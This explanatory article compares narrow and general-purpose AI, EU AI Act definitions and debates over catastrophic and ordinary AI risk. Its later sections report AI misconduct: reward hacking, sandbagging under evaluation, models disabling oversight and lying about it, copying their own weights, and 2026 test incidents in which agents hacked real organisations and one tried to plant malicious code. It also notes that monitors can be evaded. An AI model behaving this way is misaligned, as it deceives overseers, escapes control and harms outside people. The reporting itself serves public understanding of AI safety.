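# Expert and public concern about the risks of general-purpose AI built by companies

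## How general-purpose AI differs from narrow AI

General-purpose AI can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising contracts and explaining physics problems. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of related tasks, and its developers build and test it for those alone. Spam filters, chess programs and software that looks for tumours in X-ray images are narrow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose, as are many AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

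A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI, and people disagree about how dangerous it is. Some researchers fear a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale, though surveys set the threshold differently. The extreme case is existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. This could happen through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Other researchers think the harms that matter are ordinary and already happening. The companies themselves say the technology is dangerous but worth building. Surveys of AI researchers and the public give some evidence of who worries about which risks. Most of this argument is about general-purpose AI, and much of it depends on what "general" means.

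### One question, or any question

Transpara, the AI system used in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, is a very clear example of narrow AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, in the usual way. In the other, radiologists worked with Transpara.

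Lång, Josefsson and colleagues described what Transpara did in their 2023 paper on the trial's safety results, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. Examinations that scored 10, roughly a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. Its only other function was to mark suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher. ScreenPoint Medical, the Dutch company behind it, had developed it with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, including more than 10,000 cancers annotated from biopsy results. A biopsy settles whether a lump is cancer, so the training data came with correct answers to that one question.

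The system was also easy to test because it did only one task. Radiologists caught 80.5% of cancers at screening with Transpara and 73.8% without it, and both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that surfaced between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error ran from 35% fewer such cancers with AI to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more, so the result met their standard.

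New versions of a narrow AI system can be tested on the same task as earlier ones. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2024), cleared Transpara 2.1.0 for one stated use, as a reading aid for physicians who interpret breast screening images. ScreenPoint had tested it on 10,207 examinations kept out of development, including 1,350 with biopsy-proven cancer. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an old and a new version on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The evidence still has gaps. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists several: the evidence comes from one country, one type of mammography machine, and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Another trial of the same kind could fill these gaps.

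Claude Fable 5.1 is a general assistant from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, describes the product simply as an assistant. Transpara has a short statement of what it is for, whereas Anthropic has a usage policy that sets out what customers may not do with the model, attaches conditions to some high-risk uses, and leaves all other uses open.

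Testing a general-purpose model is different from testing a narrow one. The card runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects including help with biological weapons, responses to suicidal users, political bias, organic chemistry and legal work, with no single pass mark. Some of the tests did not give a clear result. In one, Anthropic had a version of the model without safeguards run online influence campaigns. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the model seemed to have hit the test's ceiling and partly because the people it was trying to influence were simulated.

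The range of uses for general-purpose AI also changes with new versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Fable 5.1's November 2026 successor, offers the model for coding, finance, scientific research, hardware design and directing teams of more than a thousand subordinate agents. On a test of simulated robot control, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 64.9%. An update to Transpara makes it better at reading mammograms, while a new general assistant may do things the old one could barely do.

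### Where the breadth comes from

A general-purpose model's breadth starts with its training data. Anthropic trained Fable 5.1 on material from the public internet, on other datasets (some public, some private) and on data that other AI models had produced. Most material of this kind doesn't need human labels, because the correct answer at each point is the next piece of text. Training software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a passage. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigned the actual next token a probability of p, the error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 0.1 when p is 0.9. The software adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error slightly, then repeats the process with the next passage. Engineers call this self-supervised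 learning, and they train large models on trillions of tokens this way.

Predicting the next token is strictly one task, but doing it well requires an unusually wide range of abilities. The web pages used for training may contain recipes, mathematical proofs, court rulings or computer programs in any of a dozen languages, and parameters that work only for recipes will do badly on the rest. Lowering the error across the whole collection requires parameters that can handle arithmetic, grammar, French and code, even though none of these was a separate training task.

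Developers call this stage pretraining. They follow it with post-training, further rounds of training that shape the model into an assistant that follows requests and behaves as the company wants. Even then the model has no fixed task, and the user types in whatever task they want done. Transpara's task, by contrast, was set from the start by the biopsy results, and the rest of its development was directed at that task.

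Training produces a *model*, in effect a very large file of numbers. People use a *system*, a product with an interface, safeguards, sometimes access to the web, and at least one model inside. Several systems can use the same model. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. The company sells Fable to the general public with safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and gives vetted organisations access to Mythos with looser safeguards. The same model also powers Claude Security, a product that scans software for vulnerabilities. A system can also contain several models. When the safeguards on Fable 5.2 flag a question about cybersecurity, most Claude applications pass it to an older and less capable model.

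A test result for one product may not hold for another, even if both use the same model. People can also sometimes use a product built for a narrow purpose in other ways. The video game AI Dungeon used GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, only for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right prompts they could use GPT-3's other capabilities.

### The definitions in European law

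The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, treats the two kinds of AI differently. It regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains. Regulating by risk is fairly natural for a narrow system, since a known purpose suggests known risks, but a model with no fixed purpose needs another basis for regulation.

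It took several attempts to define general-purpose AI. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) complained that a 2022 draft definition was so loose that it might cover linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data. They cited a survey of European start-ups in which 45% said their products were general-purpose under that draft and another 13% were not sure.

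Article 3(63) of the final Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and is of a kind that developers can build into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how a company puts the model on the market, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that builds on such a model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or integrate it into other AI systems. Claude Security arguably falls outside Article 3(66) because it serves one purpose, although the model inside it falls well within Article 3(63).

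Neither article gives a number, and a company wondering whether the law applies to it would like one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply it. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if two things are true:

- its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

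FLOP stands for floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. The Commission chose this measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. It chose language because a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

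For many language models the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in training. The 6 comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the software works out how to adjust it. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

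6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This model's 7.5 × 10²² is three quarters of the threshold. The Commission allows an error of up to 30% in the figure a developer reports, but even adding 30% would leave the model just short. A smaller model can still exceed the threshold if it is trained on enough data. Another of the examples has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which brings its total to 1.3 × 10²³, above the threshold.

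The criterion is only a guide to the legal definition. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech. It has ten times the necessary compute and it generates text, so it meets both conditions. It is still not a general-purpose model, because the Act's definition depends on the range of tasks a model can do competently, and this one can only transcribe. The Commission excludes models that only turn text into speech, or only write songs, for the same reason. Models for chess or weather do not meet the criterion at all, since they generate no language, images or video of the kind it covers. Conversely, a model trained with less compute than the criterion requires still counts as general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

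The Act itself sets a separate threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore carries *systemic risk*. The count is stricter for this threshold. If a developer generates 100 pieces of private training text and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. However, developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger one does not count. The small model can therefore be more capable than its official total suggests. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk to deal with such cases.

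The presumption of systemic risk can be challenged and is not a finding that the model is dangerous. A company that expects its model to cross the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. It cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing a systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. If the classification stands, the company has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. "Systemic risk" is broader than catastrophic risk. It covers any significant effect on the EU market that comes from a model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

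These duties have been enforceable only since 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control among the risks that makers of the most advanced models must address, alongside cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model makers on 24 August.

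### Kind or degree

Compute is a proxy for generality. Uuk and colleagues assessed four ways to measure generality directly, and the speech transcriber is a good test of each.

The simplest way to distinguish general-purpose AI from narrow AI is to count the tasks a system can do. One proposal would classify a system as general-purpose if it could do around ten tasks from an official EU list. No such list exists, and the lists that might serve as models define tasks differently. O*NET, an American database of occupations, has one list of 19,500 tasks and another of 300 broader activities. A transcription system would do only one task on a coarse list, but dozens on a list fine enough to count court hearings, medical dictation and film dialogue separately in each language. Developers who wanted to avoid regulation would have reason to argue for the coarse list, and someone would have to keep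 either list up to date.

Counting the tasks a system can do also ignores how well it does them. A crude autocomplete program could in principle finish a complex report, but the report would be terrible. A second approach measures performance on standard tests, or benchmarks, across many tasks. A speech transcription program would score near the top in speech recognition and zero elsewhere, which correctly identifies it as narrow. But this result depends on someone choosing a broad enough set of benchmarks, just as counting depends on someone choosing the list of tasks. Someone must also decide what score is good enough.

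Adaptability, meaning how readily a system takes on a new task from a description or a few examples, is a better way to distinguish general-purpose AI from narrow AI. A chatbot will sort complaints by urgency if a user explains what counts as urgent. The transcriber can't follow that explanation and would only transcribe it if the user read it aloud. With enough new data, however, a developer might retrain the transcriber to translate, or Transpara to read chest X-rays, so the measure works only with a limit on how much retraining is allowed. Uuk and colleagues add that some systems without a fixed purpose do not adapt in this way.

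Their last candidate is emergence, the appearance of abilities in a larger model that a smaller one of the same design lacked. They cite a count of more than 100 examples in language models. Emergence matters because a developer may not know everything a model can do, even after training it. But it is a weak test of generality, because nobody can reliably identify it in advance and its absence proves little. Some abilities also look sudden only because a benchmark gives no credit for nearly correct answers. And if the transcriber, once large enough, began to translate without any training for it, that would be surprising, but the system would still perform only two tasks.

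Uuk and colleagues suggested that a system should count as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any one of the four criteria, but they also advised regulators to use the criteria together. The transcriber is a reason to use them together, because it would qualify on number of tasks alone if tasks were counted generously. Adaptability comes closest to what people seem to mean by "general", and performance can be used to check that the system does its new tasks properly.

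On this evidence, generality is a matter of degree. There is no natural way to count tasks, every measure needs a threshold that somebody has to choose, and the Commission's criterion has exceptions in both directions. The difference between narrow and general systems can still be very large in practice. Transpara's developer chose its task before training began, and a trial could check how well it did that task, whereas Claude's users choose its tasks after training and no list of tests can cover every request. This is one reason some researchers think breadth itself adds to the danger.

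### Why a few companies build the most capable models

Organizations other than companies can use the same method. When the Commission was choosing its lower threshold, it excluded several example models trained with less than 10²³ FLOP because academic groups and research non-profits had made them purely for research. But training costs rise with the amount of compute used, which makes larger models harder for these groups to afford.

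The Commission's guidelines give a second formula, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. One example uses an Nvidia H100 chip with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 50% of that speed. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The table applies that figure to training runs of three sizes, with an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

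| Training compute | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 26 | about $110,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 2,600 | about $11 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | about 260,000 | about $1.1 billion |

A university department could afford the first sum in the table, but hardly any could afford the last. The table leaves out the costs of failed experiments, salaries, data and testing. The bottom row illustrates scale and is not an estimate for any particular model.

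Companies can spend such sums because general-purpose models have many uses, which also makes the models hard to test. ScreenPoint sells to clinics that screen for breast cancer, while Anthropic can sell one model, Fable 5.2, to programmers, banks and laboratories and spread the cost of training across all of them. It charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. As competitive models become more expensive to build, fewer companies can afford to build them.

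It is hard to say exactly how few companies make the leading general-purpose models. On its page for Fable 5.2, Anthropic compares the model only with its own earlier ones and with those of OpenAI and Google, but companies choose which rivals to include in such tables. The European Parliament also names Mistral, a French firm, among the makers of general-purpose models. Outsiders cannot work out the size of the lead from the Commission's formulas, because the formulas require a model's parameter count (P). *Behold Mythos!* records that Anthropic did not disclose the parameter count, architecture or training data of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

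## The view that general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe

Some researchers think general-purpose AI is dangerous because of its breadth. As they see it, a company trains a model on material from almost every field, finds out afterwards what it can do, sells it inside many products and increasingly lets it act without supervision. The company does this in a hurry because its rivals are doing the same. A serious fault could then go unnoticed until it had caused harm on a very large scale. For example, someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, or an AI system might escape human control. The worst outcome they consider is human extinction.

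### How the warning became public

Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who helped to found computing, all raised versions of this worry before general-purpose AI existed. It reached a wide public in 2023 through two open letters. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did many academics.

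The Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) explained as AI vastly more capable than humans. They want the prohibition to last until both scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it.

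AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at the launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now dated March 2026, also lists the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatures.

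That total is weak evidence of how common the view is, because the signatories chose to sign and are not a representative sample of researchers or the public. The statement also gives no reason for the ban, so a person might sign it because they fear extinction, fear losing their job, or dislike the companies.

Krueger (2026), a professor at the Montreal AI institute Mila, argued in January that reducing the risk of extinction should override other priorities, because other efforts to make society resilient are pointless if humanity dies out.

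### Hidden abilities and incomplete tests

The argument starts with training. Nobody specifies in advance which skills a model will learn from its training text, and it learns dangerous skills along with the rest, because the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher may also help someone planning an attack.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the main collection of evidence on whether general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a general reasoning model, beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models as a precaution, after they tested the trained models and could not rule out their helping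 a novice to develop biological or chemical weapons.

To build a weapon, an attacker who got good answers about virology from an AI model would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Some experts think these barriers stop most novices. Researchers have tried to measure the difference AI makes by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but a later one, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially. That study used harmless stand-in tasks, partly because laws and treaties restrict research on real weapons.

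The early studies were small and tested weaker models, so they offer little reassurance about current ones. On this evidence, training produces hazardous knowledge that nobody specified. It is still unclear how much this knowledge adds to the danger in practice.

A sceptic might add that biological knowledge is no longer a hidden ability, because the big developers now routinely test for it. People who fear a catastrophe reply that companies can test only for dangers they have thought of. Even Anthropic's long test report on Fable 5.1 covered only a small part of what customers might ask the model to do.

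However, no product is tested for every use. Carmakers do not test on every road, and even Transpara's trial covered only one country and one type of mammography machine. Engineers test a sample of uses, watch what happens after release and fix what goes wrong. AI companies can do the same. They can filter requests and answers, monitor use of the model and layer safeguards so that one catches what another misses.

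Test results are useful only if a model behaves the same way in use, and Bengio and colleagues collected several signs that general-purpose models may not. Leading models can pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Some models find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. During two evaluations, o3 produced written reasoning about the possibility that it was being tested, including one passage about whether to do badly on purpose in order to be deployed.

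A general-purpose model takes in the whole context of a request, including clues that the request is artificial, and may respond to those clues. Testers of mammography software don't have this problem. Transpara, for example, scores an image the same way whether it comes from a trial or a clinic. The claim that general-purpose models may respond to signs of testing is probably the best-supported step in the argument. It implies that a clean test result is weaker evidence of safety for a general model than for a narrow one, but it doesn't show that tests have already missed a catastrophic ability.

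### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

Some narrow AI systems used in biology are no safer than general-purpose ones, so breadth is not the only source of danger. Bengio and colleagues describe a large class of AI tools that developers train on biological or chemical data to identify or design molecules. In an early demonstration, researchers made trivial changes to a tool for making molecules less toxic and used it to make them more toxic.

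Many such tools are easy to get. One study rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A separate study of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

One possible reply is that the most powerful of these tools are not really narrow. Bengio and colleagues count a biological model as general-purpose if users can adapt it to a wide variety of scientific tasks. Researchers have used one such model to generate a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. But this reply depends mostly on a broad definition of "general-purpose". A model that only designs proteins would not meet the European Commission's criterion, and it cannot draft a contract or plan a journey. Any danger from such a model comes from its strong ability in one hazardous subject.

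One argument for this view is that general-purpose AI puts specialised tools within more people's reach. Many of these tools take expertise to operate, but an AI agent can run them for someone who types requests in ordinary English. Developers have already added chat interfaces to chemical and biological design software. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps novices, and they call the effect on overall risk unclear.

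General-purpose agents might also defeat attempts to keep dangerous tools private. In October 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported tests of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will protect less than it seems to. The institute also studied removing hazardous material from the training data of protein models that anyone can download. This filtering worked well, but further training by whoever downloads the model may undo it.

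The objection therefore refutes the claim that only general-purpose AI could contribute to a catastrophe, but general-purpose AI is no safer as a result. A government that accepted the objection would have to monitor specialised biological tools as well as chatbots.

### Shared flaws and early releases

A flaw in a general-purpose model can affect every product that uses it, whereas a flaw in Transpara affects breast screening. By the end of 2025, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and only a few companies made the models behind them. Agents that share a model may also fail in the same way at the same time. For example, if a bank uses one agent to check another's work and both run on the same model, the checker may repeat the mistake it was supposed to catch.

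Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence of such failures in products already in use, but at least one later essay claims that they have happened since. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (2026) wrote that flaws in widely used open-source models had caused several incidents that year. According to the essay, the same defect had harmed companies in dozens of countries, and conflicting national rules on disclosure had delayed the response. The essay appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, under the name Qing Yuan. It doesn't identify the models or the companies, so the claim is hard to check.

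A company that runs its own model can fix a flaw in every product built on it with a single correction. Products also have different safeguards, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do, so a fault in the model need not appear in all of them. Both protections are much weaker for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can remove the safeguards more easily. With either kind of model, somebody has to notice a flaw before anybody can repair it. Still, a widespread flaw is not necessarily catastrophic. Millions of people have received false answers from chatbots, and the harm has been real but ordinary.

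Companies could reduce all these risks by waiting to release a model until they understood it better. People who fear a catastrophe think that competition prevents this, because a company that delays a release loses customers to its rivals, and the delay does little for safety if the rivals release similar models anyway. According to Bengio and colleagues, organisations that use AI also face pressure to save money on safeguards and to adopt AI early, in the hope of a lasting advantage.

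Some people who make this argument have worked for the companies. Jacob Coxon spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance of this happening within a decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

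Companies have reasons to be careful, since they can lose customers and face lawsuits after a bad failure. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated documents on how they would manage the risks of more capable models, and the extra safeguards on that year's models show that such commitments can have some effect. But most of the commitments are voluntary, and a company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. Ordinary commercial caution is likely to be too weak for harms that fall mainly on other people. The European Union has placed new duties on developers to try to correct this.

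Competition between countries makes the problem harder, because a government that believes it is in a race may conclude that it has to win. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Anthropic's warnings should be taken seriously but should not become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) wants the United States and China to slow the race and set up direct channels for companies and researchers to share safety information.

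### Agents beyond correction

The most disputed part of the argument is that people might be unable to correct an AI system once it has gone wrong. Someone usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent can send a message, run a program or spend money before anyone has looked, which leaves fewer chances to intervene.

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for something more extreme, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They think that three conditions would allow this to happen:

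- The system has abilities that could undermine human control, such as deceiving people, carrying out long plans and copying itself to other computers.
- It has a tendency to use those abilities against its developers' or users' intentions.
- People have deployed it where it can do serious damage, for example with access to a power grid or to cloud computing.

Someone could deliberately direct an AI system to escape control, but the more common fear is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what people intended. This can happen without anyone wanting it to when training rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

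A system can also learn the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. It still played the game skillfully, but it was pursuing the wrong goal. This is harmless in a game, but the fear is that a far more capable system could pursue a mistaken goal in the real world, and that it might resist correction because correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

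Laboratory experiments have produced parts of this behaviour. In one study, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. A model in the same study copied what researchers had presented as its own code and parameters to a new server.

Sceptics point out that researchers constructed these situations, and that ordering a model to succeed at all costs strongly influences its behaviour. They also doubt that agents have the necessary abilities. The agents that Bengio and colleagues reviewed lost track of long tasks, coped badly with unexpected obstacles and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. Some sceptics think AI will never have the abilities required, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

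Those who take the risk seriously reply that AI abilities are growing fast. Starting in 2019, the length of task that AI agents could complete doubled about every seven months, more than tripling each year. Monitoring is also fallible, because when developers penalise behaviour that a monitor flags, the model may learn to produce outputs that the monitor misses.

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems could not cause a loss of control but were improving in the relevant abilities. They reported that experts disagree widely, with some considering extinction plausible and others dismissing it. Their conclusion carries some weight because the contributors hold differing views. Bengio, who chaired the project, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, while its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic about such warnings. The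 group made no policy recommendations.

However, their evidence stopped in December 2025, and their account of agents' limits soon became dated. They wrote that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November 2026, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 as a model that could direct more than a thousand other agents.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into real computer systems during safety tests. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.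 Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

AISI found a different kind of case in its own tests. Its testers had given the agents internet access on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what the team had found as "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs across seven models and flagged 19, about one in six. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI said no harm resulted.

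None of this was loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. Staff found out what the agents had done, and nobody had to struggle to regain control of them. The testers had given the models hacking tasks, switched off safeguards and, in Anthropic's cases, told the models that the targets were simulated. A sceptic could fairly say that the models followed instructions and the humans made the mistakes.

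Anthropic's assessment in September weakened that defence. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It also signed an agreement for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently with access to transcripts and employees.

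AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, was more worrying. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. A developer who had only asked such questions would have been falsely reassured. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

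A developer can miss incidents like these even when it looks for them. AISI's security team caught its case during a routine evaluation, whereas Anthropic found its first three by going back through old transcripts. Its automated search of 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth case, which the company disclosed on 9 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. Such cases therefore seem to be very rare.

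The evidence for the catastrophic view is stronger after these incidents than it was in February. The clearest earlier examples of agents acting against human intentions came from experiments with simulated targets, whereas the summer's incidents involved real ones. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "a shift in the risk landscape", because agents can now cause harm when nobody is trying to misuse them. That is still far short of an agent holding out against people determined to stop it, and the incidents provide no evidence that one could.

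### A warning in *Qiushi*

The warnings from American researchers also drew attention in China. In September, the Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. Thorbecke mentions a Beijing safety framework that warns of a self-accelerating trend in AI.

The essay in *Qiushi* followed on 16 November. 青原 wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 added that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Like the Western argument, the essay assumes that traditional assessments cannot easily predict the limits of what advanced agents can do.

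The warning attracted notice mainly because of where it appeared. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on existential risk. But the warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The same paragraph first deals with faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and much of the rest of the essay concerns unequal access to AI and foreign export controls. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and some readers may take the essay as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

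Four days after the essay appeared, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's record of their meeting gives little further detail. On 27 November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published on the journal's website, 求是网, repeated the sentence about human survival. A companion article published there the same day, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), called for safety limits that no one may cross and for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also asked governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The essay did not call for slowing AI down or for the prohibition that Bengio, Hinton and the other signatories had demanded a year earlier.

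## The view that the harms are ordinary and already here

Other researchers think extinction is the wrong danger to warn about. They care more about what people and companies already do with AI. Companies use it to replace copywriters, police forces buy software that supposedly recognises criminals, and fraudsters use it to write more convincing emails. Most of these researchers expect AI to do damage the way earlier technologies did, through bad incentives and weak rules.

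Two groups hold versions of this view. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. A looser group of scholars in AI ethics and the social study of science and technology traces the harms to choices that companies make. The two groups agree on many of the harms but disagree about what causes them and what to do about them.

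### Why the change may take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people stayed in charge. They reject the view of AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They use "normal" to describe AI today, to predict its future and to recommend how to treat it.

Their forecast depends on dividing progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, people decide to use them, and use spreads through the economy as organisations change how they work. A laboratory can speed up the invention, but the later stages depend on managers, customers, regulators and courts.

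Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Safety concerns further slow the development and use of AI. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers could not learn by crashing millions of real cars. Hospitals also have reason to be cautious. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed about two thirds of cases.

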